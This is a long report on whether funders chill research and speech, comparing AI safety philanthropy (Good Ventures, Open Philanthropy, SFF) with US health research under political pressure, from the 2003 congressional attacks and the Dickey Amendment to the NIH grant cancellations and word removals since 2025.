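The two explanations imply different cuts. A donor mainly protecting his reputation would drop whatever attracts bad press, while one who feels responsible for each grant would drop whatever he can't defend with conviction. One forum reader pointed out that most of the past year's negative coverage had been about areas that Good Ventures would keep funding, such as catastrophic risks from AI, which fits Moskovitz's account better than Habryka's. But Moskovitz accepted that publicity was one of his concerns, and said the areas he had cut were those where he had little conviction and expected the most pain.

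The donors' motive matters less to a researcher choosing a topic than whether she can tell what they will accept. Moskovitz declined to explain specific decisions because he thought each detail would give critics something else to attack, so his grantees had to guess where the limits were.

Some of the cuts were closer to a penalty for speech than to a choice of topic. They affected several organisations linked to the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. Habryka described the policy as more like blacklisting a community than changing priorities. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to pick out individual grants, but needed a broader rule because he couldn't predict which ones he would later regret. He objected to the rationalists' habit of judging ideas separately from their associations, which he thought made room for fringe opinions. He did not want to "fuel" that habit, although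 he accepted that he couldn't control which norms other people chose.

Donors are entitled not to fund discussions they find repugnant, but a rule about a whole community also affects members who have never said anything objectionable. It gives researchers a reason to keep their distance from the group, though nobody has measured how many did.

In the same discussion, after Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz acknowledged that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's account, and he was referring to the staff who recommend grants rather than the researchers who receive them. Still, cautious staff can affect researchers indirectly. Habryka argued that staff who need to stay in agreement with Good Ventures would judge projects less accurately wherever the donors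 held strong views, because lasting disagreements are uncomfortable for both sides.

In October 2025, Good Ventures reversed some of the limits, saying it was open to funding work on the moral status of AI systems, a wider range of conservative AI policy work, and some research on long-term strategy. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, since it was already working with more outside donors. But a researcher who wanted to study AI welfare in 2024 had to find another backer or choose another subject, and someone who had changed careers by the time of the reversal may not have come back. The funder has confirmed this agenda steering, although it concerned a small part of AI safety.

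### Conservative policy work

During the 2024 exchange, Muehlhauser also confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move, and he rejected a forum user's claim that the foundation avoided anything even slightly right of centre. It was already funding work that engaged with Republicans, such as fellowships that place experts in government. Some conservative policy groups still fell outside its limits in 2026.

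He mentioned the limit only after a reader questioned him. His original post had said that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to "several funders", without mentioning that Good Ventures would not consider some of them. The reader didn't object to donors following their own values, but argued that when one funder is so important, people choosing a career need to know what it won't support. Someone who thinks conservative outreach is neglected might do more good by earning money to fund it than by starting a group that the main funder won't back.

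Muehlhauser replied that the limit should make little difference to anyone's plans. He said his team had been looking for strong right-of-centre projects for years and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available from other donors, but that there were too few good proposals. Habryka disagreed. He thought Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had left it out of touch with the people who could do such work. He knew of one or two projects that had eventually found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy had, on balance, slightly hindered them. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had judged those projects to be weak.

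Neither of them could show what would have happened without the limit. A shortage of proposals might mean that few conservatives are interested in catastrophic risks from AI, or that those who are don't apply because they do not expect to get funding. Muehlhauser also noted that most people in AI policy were left of centre, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, so the funder's choices may not explain the field's politics. But a funder that finds people through its existing contacts will tend to select more people like them, even if nobody intends it.

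### Can other donors fill the gaps?

Habryka estimated in 2024 that at least 90%, and probably about 95%, of the money Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. He counted only grants that other donors would not have made anyway. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, particularly for his own team, which worked on AI policy. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks in the past year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had dropped. He acknowledged that those donors declined most of the team's recommendations.

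Other donors have become more important since then. According to Berger's figures, they supplied about a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. That share covers every cause, and the figures do not separate out money for projects that Good Ventures had refused. Still, they suggest that researchers whose work Good Ventures would not fund had a better chance of finding support in 2025 than Habryka's estimate implied for 2024.

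Habryka also accused Open Philanthropy of making it harder for alternative funders to develop. He had worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help donors besides Jaan Tallinn give to the same causes. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined to fund either and that its staff discouraged him from working on them. Another reader replied that Tallinn, who was already giving through such programmes, was their natural backer. Habryka agreed that refusing the money was "not a crazy decision" but said that the discouragement had done more damage.

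Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and that he, too, wanted more funders. Berger had described relying on one funder as a structural risk when he announced the exits. Given these statements, a deliberate attempt to keep out other funders is unlikely. Even so, if Habryka's account is right, a few discouraging conversations with staff may have delayed the other donors both men wanted.

### Ties to Anthropic

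Other critics worry more about what funders own than about what they refuse to support. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, has grown too close to AI companies. Many of AI safety's funders and researchers come from this movement. If its donors profit from an AI company, researchers may hesitate to criticise that company.

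Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on his draft reported that an AI model estimated the chance at 10%, and said they would have guessed higher. Such a crash would hurt even grantees who had never met anyone from an AI company, because their donors would have less to give.

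New money may bring further ties. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that around $40 billion a year in further giving depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. A nonprofit that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff has a reason to be cautious in how it describes the company, but this is not evidence that any nonprofit has been.

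Muehlhauser denied that his team wanted its grantees to go easy on AI companies. He wrote that the leading companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate safety precautions, and he wanted people to celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He said several grantees regularly criticised the companies in official statements, but he thought such criticism was still too rare. Some grantees had also proposed regulations that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

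When readers doubted that this was common, he posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. He described it as a convenience sample, made up of whatever examples were easy to find. One reader questioned whether a journalist on the list had ever received money from Open Philanthropy. The examples show that grantees can criticise AI companies and remain grantees, but not how often other grantees decided against it.

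More recently, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents while receiving funding from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reported. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving mentioned a grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years, according to Manifund. The funder was clearly willing to support a group that examined a major AI company's failures. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so the case does not settle whether the funder's ties to Anthropic protect Anthropic from similar scrutiny.

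A fairer test would compare how often grantees criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for similar conduct, then do the same for researchers whose funders have no stake in either company. If only the grantees criticised Anthropic less than OpenAI, the financial ties would be a plausible cause. Selection could still explain part of the difference, since a donor who invested in Anthropic because he trusted its approach to safety would probably also fund researchers who trusted it.

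Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy, wrote that some organisations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies, and gave this as one reason for wanting more donors. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in AI companies they invest in, to keep their policy funding independent.

### The grant SFF withdrew

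The only documented case of an AI safety funder withdrawing money because of a researcher's speech involves SFF. On 30 September 2026, SFF published the recommendations from its main grant round, including one for John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of aligning AI with human aims. Three days later, it announced that it was withdrawing this recommendation. Manifund quotes SFF's explanation that Wentworth had made public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a smaller advance grant, and the funders said they would not pay the rest.

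SFF gave its reason for the penalty, but Manifund's account does not describe the researcher's statements, so it is hard to judge whether the penalty was reasonable. Withdrawing a grant because he had criticised SFF's theory of AI risk would seriously restrict debate, but few people would object if he had called for violence. The quoted explanation is broad enough to cover either case, and it is not evidence that he did either.

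Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF's grant rounds, had published a related policy a few weeks earlier, in September. It said that it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The first rule is fairly clear, but the second could cover much lawful advocacy, such as an advertisement that accuses AI companies of gambling with children's lives. An applicant would have to predict how the public would react to her work and how SFC would judge that reaction.

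Applications for the 2026 round had closed in April, so applicants could not take this statement into account. Some had already lost out, because SFC had not gone ahead with some grants that SFF's own evaluators had recommended. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged this in September and said the process had caused confusion and a backlash from some of the evaluators.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, SFC claims the right to decline any grant whose risks it thinks outweigh the benefits, because it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange. The company has an advisory panel for disputed grants, and it looks especially to organisations active in the same area as the grant. It asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposals in 2026, according to Manifund, and each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion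 or abstain.

An organisation that already works in an area probably knows which projects have gone wrong, so its advice is useful. But it may also be the applicant's rival or the target of her criticism. Most of the members' names are not public, so an applicant can't tell which of her peers SFC might ask about her. A researcher who expects to apply again now has a reason to avoid offending other organisations as well as the funder.

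Wentworth's case alone does not establish that SFF chills its grantees, because that depends on how other grantees respond. SFF's openness may help, since a funder that silently declined to renew a grant would leave people to guess why. But SFF's explanation gives so little detail that a cautious grantee may avoid far more than whatever SFF objected to.

### What nobody has measured

No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers whether they have avoided criticising a funder. The closest evidence is testimony in online discussions, where it is hard to separate fear of funders from other worries. In the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures, one person passed on what former grantees had said about Open Philanthropy, but wouldn't identify any sources because that might reveal who was behind the account. Another wrote that many people avoided posting important things on the same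 forum because the replies could be unpleasant. A researcher might stay off the forum for that reason even if her funding were secure.

A survey could use a list experiment to estimate how many researchers have censored themselves without any of them having to admit it. Respondents are split at random into two groups, and each person reports only how many statements on a list are true of them. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have avoided criticising a funder because it might cost me money". If the second group's average is 0.3 higher, about 30% of respondents have censored themselves.

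The method needs many respondents, and AI safety has only about 1,100 full-time workers. Suppose 400 of them answered, 200 in each group, and their totals had a standard deviation of about one item. The standard error of the difference would be √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the estimate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 percentage points. The survey could detect self-censorship if 40% of the field did it, but it could not reliably distinguish 10% from none. Direct questions would be more precise, but only if people trusted the surveyor enough to answer honestly.

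There is no publicly known case of a philanthropic AI safety funder suppressing a finding, for example by making a grant's renewal depend on softening a paper's conclusion. Cremer and Kemp published their paper despite the warnings. The grants that SFC declined to arrange would have funded future work, so its refusal did not block any existing finding.

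## How did congressional attacks change what US health researchers studied?

There seems to be no survey of self-censorship among AI safety researchers, but there is one of US health researchers. The sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed researchers whose NIH grants were attacked in 2003 by members of Congress and a religious lobbying group. An earlier dispute over gun research did longer-lasting damage. Although the rule Congress passed didn't forbid the research, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) nearly stopped funding it for more than twenty years.

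### The list

On 10 July 2003, Pat Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, asked the House of Representatives to stop the NIH from funding four studies, on Asian sex workers in San Francisco, transgender American Indians, the sexual habits of older men, and the effect of mood and arousal on sexual risk-taking. His amendment also covered a fifth grant, to study the people and ecosystem around a panda reserve in China. Toomey wanted the money to go to research on "devastating diseases" and did not object to private donors paying for the studies (Congressional Record, 2003). His office put the four original grants at $1.5 million, or about one dollar in every 18,000 that the NIH spent that year (*Toomey Applauds Hearing on NIH Oversight*, 2003).

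Ralph Regula, the Republican who led the opposition to the amendment, said its sponsors had picked the grants from a database that held a single paragraph on each of 40,000 projects. He warned that singling out grants in this way would "put a chill on medical research". The amendment lost by 212 votes to 210.

The matter came up again on 2 October, when NIH director Elias Zerhouni testified at a joint hearing of two congressional committees. One congressman asked how the NIH could stop a project that peer review had approved. He also complained that the agency was paying people to drink alcohol and watch pornography. COSSA's *Washington Update* (2003), the newsletter of an association that lobbies for social science, reported that the congressman had conflated two parts of an application and that the grant didn't involve alcohol. When another congressman asked whether the NIH was advising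 applicants to avoid words that might upset Congress, Zerhouni said no.

Michael Ferguson, a Republican from New Jersey, wanted a written account of the medical benefits of ten grants. When the NIH asked the committee for his list, a staff member sent the wrong document. It named 157 researchers and more than 200 grants worth about $100 million, mostly for work on HIV, sexual behaviour and drug use. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian group that said it represented 43,000 churches, had compiled this list. Some of the grants had already ended, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH Research Under Scrutiny*. Republicans apologised for the mistake and asked the NIH to ignore the list.

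After members of Congress questioned some studies of HIV/AIDS and sexuality, NIH staff telephoned the researchers and asked many of them for short descriptions of how their projects benefited the public. The agency said it wanted to warn them and prepare a defence, and several scientists told reporters that they did not feel threatened, according to California Healthline's *NIH Notifies Researchers That Congress Questions Some HIV/AIDS, Sexuality Studies*. But Liana Clark, a Philadelphia doctor with a $300,000 grant to study teenagers' misconceptions about birth control, was reconsidering whether to apply for another, because she did not see how she could if politics was going to affect the funding, according to CBS News' *Sex, AIDS Research Under Scrutiny*.

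Zerhouni then ordered a review of about 190 of the studies. Staff checked whether each was relevant to public health, used sound and ethical methods, had gone through proper review, and received funding proportionate to the burden of sexually related disease. In January 2004, he told his advisory committee that every grant had deserved its funding and should continue, according to Garnett's *Zerhouni Discusses Principles of Collaboration at 87th ACD Meeting*. He told Congress the same in a letter. No researcher lost a grant, unlike in the cancellations since 2025. But the letter also promised discussions to make sure that such research was better explained and "prioritized appropriately", according to California Healthline's *NIH Director Elias Zerhouni Defends Sexual Health-Related Studies in Letter to Lawmakers*. An anxious researcher could have taken this promise as a warning.

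### What the researchers changed

Kempner studied all 162 researchers whose grants Congress had questioned by name or whose names were on the list. Between October 2005 and June 2006 she interviewed 30 of them for about an hour each, choosing people who differed in seniority, type of employer and how publicly politicians had attacked them. She used the interviews to write a survey, sent it to all 162, and received 82 replies.

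| What respondents reported because of the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
| Changed career | 5% (four people) |

The researchers removed words including "gay", "AIDS", "needle-exchange" and "sex workers". One respondent now claimed to study "women at risk". Most assumed the Coalition had found them by searching the NIH's public grant database for keywords, so deleting those words was a sensible defence. Most regarded the change as cosmetic.

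About a quarter of respondents also changed the research itself. One stopped studying single people from sexual minorities and turned to the sexual health of monogamous, married heterosexuals. Another added abstinence to a study despite believing it had been shown not to work. A third set aside a proposal on men who have sex with men instead of revising it in response to reviewers' comments. Respondents also avoided abortion, emergency contraception, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health of adolescents.

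In Kempner's survey, three times as many researchers changed their wording as dropped a study. This makes sense, because changing a title is easy, while abandoning a project can waste years of work. Changes in the language of applications may therefore be an early sign of a chilling effect, although Kempner surveyed people only once and couldn't show that the same person first changed her words and later her topic. The changed wording also meant that a keyword search of the database would show less research on gay men even if every project had continued, so Kempner could not tell whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen.

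Some researchers told Kempner that NIH project officers, the staff who advise applicants, often recommended removing sensitive words, and a few said the advice amounted to doing a different project. Raynard Kington, the NIH's acting director in 2008, denied this. "We have not encouraged them to change their wording," he said in Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* Both accounts could be true, since an officer trying to help an applicant might give advice by phone that the agency would never put in a policy. Kempner said that officers had also encouraged people to submit proposals on controversial topics, but that some researchers hadn't heard this or didn't quite believe it.

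Of the researchers who replied, 71% thought the controversy had created a chilling effect, and 55% thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they felt safe because they had already censored themselves. In the earlier formula for the cost of speaking out, they had lowered p, the chance of losing the money, by changing their applications. They had little hope of raising r, the share that other funders would replace. All but eight had applied to the NIH again, and they said in interviews that only federal grants could pay for projects as large as theirs. Large AI safety nonprofits are in a similar position with Coefficient Giving.

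Four people decided it was safest to leave. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, so they no longer had to raise their own pay from grants. One moved abroad, and one left academic research, writing that the controversy had ended their research career.

The attacks also made some researchers more determined. About 10% said they felt pride on learning they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called it a badge of honour and said it strengthened their commitment to finish the work and publicise it. Yet Kempner found that these people censored themselves too. A researcher's outspokenness in public is therefore weak evidence that she isn't censoring her grant applications, and the same caution applies to AI safety grantees who openly criticise their funders.

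### How much the survey can prove

Kempner studied one field after one controversy, without a comparison group. Researchers in any field adjust their proposals to suit funders, and competition for grants was increasing. Regula told the House in 2003 that the NIH funded about 30% of applications, and Kington put the figure at about 20% in 2008. Some respondents who blamed the controversy for a dropped project might have dropped it anyway. Kempner tried to address this by counting only changes that respondents attributed to the controversy, but they were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier. She accepted that her study could not demonstrate cause and effect.

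The finding that researchers rewrote their abstracts is the most open to doubt. The study had no comparison group of researchers whom Congress had not attacked, such as those working on diabetes, to show how many rewrite their abstracts in ordinary times. Ordinary competition is less likely to explain why a researcher would drop gay men as subjects and keep married couples.

About half of the group did not reply, and they may have changed their work more or less than those who did. At least three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, which suggests that the most frightened researchers were missing. But eight were eager to talk about what had happened to them, so affected researchers may also have been more likely to reply. Even if none of the 80 who did not reply had changed anything, about 26% of the whole group would still have altered their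 wording and about 9% would have dropped a study.

Not everyone who worked on sexual health noticed a chill. The director of domestic research at the Guttmacher Institute, a nonprofit that studies reproductive health, told Cox (2008), in *'Chilling Effect'*, that the institute had not felt constrained in seeking public money. But this was one institution's impression, whereas Kempner's respondents were people whose own names had appeared on a list.

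### The rule on gun research

In 2003 researchers became more cautious even though their funding agency stood by them, but in the case of gun research the agency itself, the CDC, drew back. In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, attached a clause to the federal spending bill with the support of the National Rifle Association. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the clause barred the use of CDC money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on firearm injury research.

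The clause prohibits advocacy and does not mention research. But if a study found that keeping a gun at home makes a death there more likely, an opponent could call its publication a way of promoting gun control. The clause didn't define where research became advocacy, and the legislators who would judge whether the CDC had crossed that line had just cut its budget. An official who approved a lawful study would gain little and might cost the agency money, while nobody would notice if she turned it down. The CDC therefore treated the clause as a ban on the research.

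The change in funding also affected which questions federally funded research could answer. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, kept funding gun studies, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. Criminal justice research concentrates on deterrence and investigation, while public health research looks for ways to prevent shootings, such as changes to neighbourhoods or social services. Prevention research lost its main federal funder, a clear case of agenda steering.

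Publications fell as well. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that research on gun violence grew, then shrank for about a decade from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and then grew again. The delay after 1996 fits the time it takes for old grants to run out and papers to appear. But the Dickey Amendment probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since gun homicides were also falling in the 1990s, which may have made the subject seem less urgent. Research began growing again before Congress restored the money, so other funders or public alarm at mass shootings must have had some effect.

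It is also hard to say how much of the damage came from fear rather than lost money. A researcher who stopped studying guns because the CDC had no money for it was not censoring herself. The budget cut explains why the existing programme closed, but fear of another cut better explains why the CDC did not fund the subject from elsewhere in its budget in the following years.

Clarifying the rule did little at first. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the NIH. In January 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Obama explained in a memorandum that the clause did not ban research and directed the health agencies to resume it. Over the next few years, the NIH funded only three studies explicitly about firearm injuries. Obama could interpret the clause, but Congress controlled the budget and could still cut it. In 2018 Congress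 accepted Obama's interpretation in a report accompanying its spending bill.

A year later, in 2019, Congress approved $25 million for gun violence research, according to *Intimate Partner Violence, Firearm Injuries and Homicides*, and the CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022. The clause remained in force with its wording unchanged, so the clear signal from those who controlled the funding made the difference.

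The Survival and Flourishing Corp's policy against recommending work that would coarsen public debate about AI is similarly vague, and John Wentworth's lost grant gave applicants a similar reason to read it cautiously. But the company controls a much smaller share of its field's money. It also wrote the policy and applies it, so it could tell applicants at any time what the policy allows, while the CDC had to wait 22 years for a comparable statement from Congress.

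Firearm injury research did not recover as soon as its funding was restored. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* describes the data after the long funding gap as "disordered and highly segmented", good enough for narrow studies but of limited use for national policy. Researchers who returned to the subject in 2020 first had to find out what data existed and whether they could combine them.

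## What have grant cancellations since 2025 done to US researchers?

In 2003, the NIH stood by every grant that Congress had questioned. Since January 2025, the agency's leaders have cancelled grants to carry out the president's policy, and have withheld money from other projects until researchers rewrote them. The NIH had cancelled grants partway through fewer than six times between 2012 and 20 January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent cited in the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). By 10 April 2026, the health department had terminated 1,392 NIH grants.

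### From executive orders to form letters

Shortly after returning to office, President Trump signed a series of orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which aim to recruit and support under-represented groups. Higher Ed Dive reported that one order told agencies to terminate "equity-related" grants. NIH officials carried out the orders through memos now included in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Plaintiffs Appendix re Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed by states that sued the agency. Matthew Memoli, then acting director, issued a directive on NIH priorities on 21 February 2025. On 4 March, staff received instructions for checking grants against those priorities. By 13 March, a senior grants official was circulating a list of projects that the agency had ended by letter the day before.

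Agencies chose many of these projects for cancellation by searching for keywords. In July 2026, in a case brought by University of California researchers, four agencies told the court that they had used "general criteria" and avoided assessing each grant individually. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research outside medicine, took its search terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. There were hundreds of terms, including "historically", "institutional" and "ally". The NIH used a shorter list with phrases such as "health equity", while the Defense Department also searched for "climate change" and "air quality management", according to Higher Ed Dive.

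These searches caught a wide range of work. The NIH cancelled an $800,000 study of how discrimination affects the health of older gay men because its title contained "structural racism". It cancelled a study of gestational diabetes among Asian Americans because of the phrase "health equality". Dozens of other projects lost their grants because they had diversity supplements, extra money that the NIH had awarded to support researchers from under-represented groups.

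Cancellation letters typically told researchers that their award "no longer effectuates agency priorities". Because this reason doesn't allege misconduct or poor work, it leaves researchers little to rebut. *Understanding social context in HIV and drug use via community-informed computational modeling* describes one cancelled grant. The NIH awarded the research team $3.8 million in August 2024 and cancelled the grant seven months later. The team appealed but got no sign that anyone was considering the appeal.

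Freezes, by contrast, can stop payments to a whole university. The NIH suspended more than $500 million to the University of California, Los Angeles, before a judge ordered it to restore the money. Researchers there could not have protected their grants by changing the titles, because the freeze did not depend on what they studied. Keyword searches give individual researchers a reason to censor themselves, while freezes put more of the pressure on university leaders.

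### Why the counts disagree

Published totals for the cancellations differ several-fold. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, used the health department's data. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, 2026) counts both cancelled and frozen grants. Ginexi (2026), a former NIH official, gave a later figure to Congress in *Written Testimony*. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) cites a count by the journal Nature that combines two agencies.

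| Source | What it counted | Period | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | NIH grants terminated | To 10 April 2026 | 1,392 |
| Oliveira | NIH grants terminated (2,291) or frozen (1,534) | February to August 2025 | 3,825 |
| Ginexi | NIH grants terminated or suspended | January 2025 to April 2026 | At least 5,468 |
| Nature | NIH and NSF grants cancelled or suspended | 2025 | 7,840 |

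Most of the gap between the figures comes from grants that were stopped and later restarted. Courts and settlements have restored many of these, and the lowest figure appears to exclude the restored grants. Grant Witness, a volunteer-run database that many news reports rely on, includes them in its totals. It also keeps adding cases it had missed, including 110 frozen grants, 151 reinstated ones and 17 terminations in June 2026 (Scott and Ross, 2026, *NIH data updates*).

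The estimates of money still missing agree much more closely. The Congressional Research Service estimated in April that terminated grants had $539 million unspent, and Scott and Ross estimated $530 million in June for grants still terminated or frozen. All the grants ever disrupted had $7.53 billion unspent at the time, so grants that the NIH has since restored account for about 93% of the money.

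Restoring a grant did not undo the damage. Ginexi testified that 383 clinical trials had lost funding by late 2025, affecting more than 74,000 patients. A trial cannot easily resume after its participants and staff have left. *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (The Chronicle of Higher Education, 2025) reports that one researcher whose grant had returned did not fully trust that there wouldn't be another termination. In the formula for the cost of speaking out, p, the chance of losing money, stays high for her even though she eventually lost little.

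The cuts also did the most harm to people with the least other funding. Oliveira notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors usually depend on a single grant, and that women are concentrated in training and early-career awards.

### Renewals held until the wording changes

By spring 2026 new cancellations had slowed, and Grant Witness reported none for the week of 16 March. The pressure had shifted to grants still running. The NIH pays for most multi-year projects a year at a time, and researchers submit a progress report before each payment. Staff normally approve 98% to 99% of these renewals, but the agency has no legal obligation to pay beyond the current year, so it can demand changes without cancelling a grant.

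NIH director Jay Bhattacharya ordered a review of the agency's research on 15 August 2025. Work that did not match the agency's priorities could be "restricted, paused, not renewed or terminated", according to a memo obtained by Fierce Biotech. Later guidance, described in NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*, required staff to scan grants with a "text analysis tool". If the tool flagged a project and staff judged that it did not fit the priorities, it would get no new money until its researchers had fixed the problem. If the project's whole premise depended on terms the administration considered unscientific, staff might have to end it.

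The agency's guidance was a form of agenda steering, meant to change the research as well as its vocabulary. It let staff fund work on health disparities only where health care or biomedical science directly influenced those disparities, and it gave poverty and employment as examples of influences that would not qualify. A researcher studying how losing a job worsens diabetes would have to find another question or another funder.

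Some of the required edits were trivial. A programme director told Government Executive (*‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’*, 2026) that if the scan flagged "diverse perspectives", either staff had to justify the word or the researcher had to change the phrase to something like "various perspectives". Staff had not received the list of flagged words, so some were compiling their own from grants that had run into trouble.

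In August 2025 a colleague told Jeremy Berg, a biochemist who once directed an NIH institute, that a grant had been renewed only after changes to its title and abstract. The NIH publishes grant titles, which rarely change from year to year, so Berg compared the 2024 and 2025 titles of 777 renewed grants. Some differences were corrected typos, but other titles had lost specific, politically sensitive words. He published the removed words as a word cloud, which does not compare the removals with ordinary editing.

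A study in the BMJ, a medical journal, compared the abstracts of 1,967 grants with the same grants' abstracts from a year earlier. Words on lists of politically sensitive terms disappeared at ten times the rate of other words, according to BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*. This is strong evidence that someone was removing particular words.

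The study's other main result is that, among 17,701 newly awarded grants, the rate of such words fell by 51% between October and November 2024, before Trump took office. This is harder to interpret because researchers usually apply many months before an award, so most of them would have written those abstracts before the election. The drop may partly reflect a different mix of grants at the start of the financial year.

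In September 2026 Berg, now an adviser to a group that campaigns against the cuts, wrote about the subject again in the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*. By then staff were checking new applications as well as existing grants, a process called "renegotiation" or "remediation". He wrote that researchers rarely discussed the process because they wanted their money.

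When a programme officer asked Bhattacharya at a 2026 meeting about staff telling applicants to remove words, he replied, "That's against my orders. There is no banned word list." He may be right in a narrow sense, since a flagged word starts a review and staff can defend it. But NIH employees compiled every term flagged at four institutes between autumn 2025 and early 2026 and gave the list to a Senate committee, as they describe in *Fact Check, Part 3* (27unihted). The list included "African American" and "Asian American" but not "white American". The NIH later removed many of these terms, though "Latinx" was still being flagged in April. *NIH Directors Decide, Except When HHS Says No* (formernih, 2026), from a former NIH employee's newsletter, cites a Nature report that senior officials were checking applications against 235 disfavoured terms.

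An unpublished, changing list may be worse for a researcher than a published ban, which would let her delete eleven words and keep the rest of her proposal. Now she has to guess what to remove, and the NIH employees advised applicants not to edit in advance because they would probably remove more than they needed to.

A funder imposes a condition if its staff make payment depend on a new title, while an applicant who deletes "gender" before anyone has objected is censoring herself. Public records of changed titles and abstracts don't show which happened.

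### The administration's case

Officials argue that they are ending wasteful or ideological spending. Bhattacharya has written that the NIH owes taxpayers the research that promises the greatest public benefit. He told a House committee in March 2026 that improving the health of minorities was essential to the agency's mission, but that he did not want to pay for politicised work that had no chance of doing so. A spokesman for the health department said the scanning tool was meant to uphold scientific rigour, and that research would continue during the review.

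Part of this case is reasonable. Voters elect governments to set priorities, and earlier governments also used research money to pursue theirs. For example, the NIH had run programmes since the 1970s, with support from Congress, to bring more women and minority scientists into research. Some applicants may have written about equity to improve their chances of funding, and for them, deleting the words may only replace one kind of conformity with another. It is also fair to ask researchers for a measurable definition of "structural racism".

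This defence fits badly with how the grants were cancelled. A keyword search cannot show whether a study is wasteful or scientifically poor. That requires reading the proposal, and these projects had already passed peer review. Agencies acknowledged in court that they had cut University of California grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration".

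The cuts did not save the NIH money, although the Congressional Research Service lists savings among the agency's stated reasons for its changes. The NIH spent its whole budget for outside grants in both the 2025 and 2026 financial years, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). It made fewer awards, down from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026, partly because it paid some grants in advance. The NSF told a court that it had not moved money from its cancelled grants to other projects.

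The disruption also affected scientists whose subjects had not been targeted. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that delays in new funding were having a broader effect than the cancellations. Awards slowed in February 2025, eight months before the government shutdown that the health department blamed for the delays. The shutdown did stop most awards for weeks.

### What researchers changed

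Three surveys asked researchers about the new policies, and their results differ widely in how well they apply to other scientists. The largest is by Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit that studies higher education. Ruediger and colleagues collected 4,003 responses from researchers at American universities and colleges in autumn 2025. Eight per cent, about 320 people, had lost a federal grant that year, and 40% said changes in federal policy had reduced the money available to them. These averages cover every discipline, including fine art, so they understate the effect in fields that rely most on federal money, such as medicine, where 51% reported a reduction.

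The survey's best-known result, that 20% of researchers had avoided certain topics, concerns state laws and policies rather than fear of a funder. By late 2025, 21 states had restricted what universities may teach about subjects such as race and gender, and 29% of respondents in those states had avoided topics. Unless more than two thirds of the sample lived in those states, some respondents elsewhere must have avoided topics too, and a few of them may have been reacting to the national mood.

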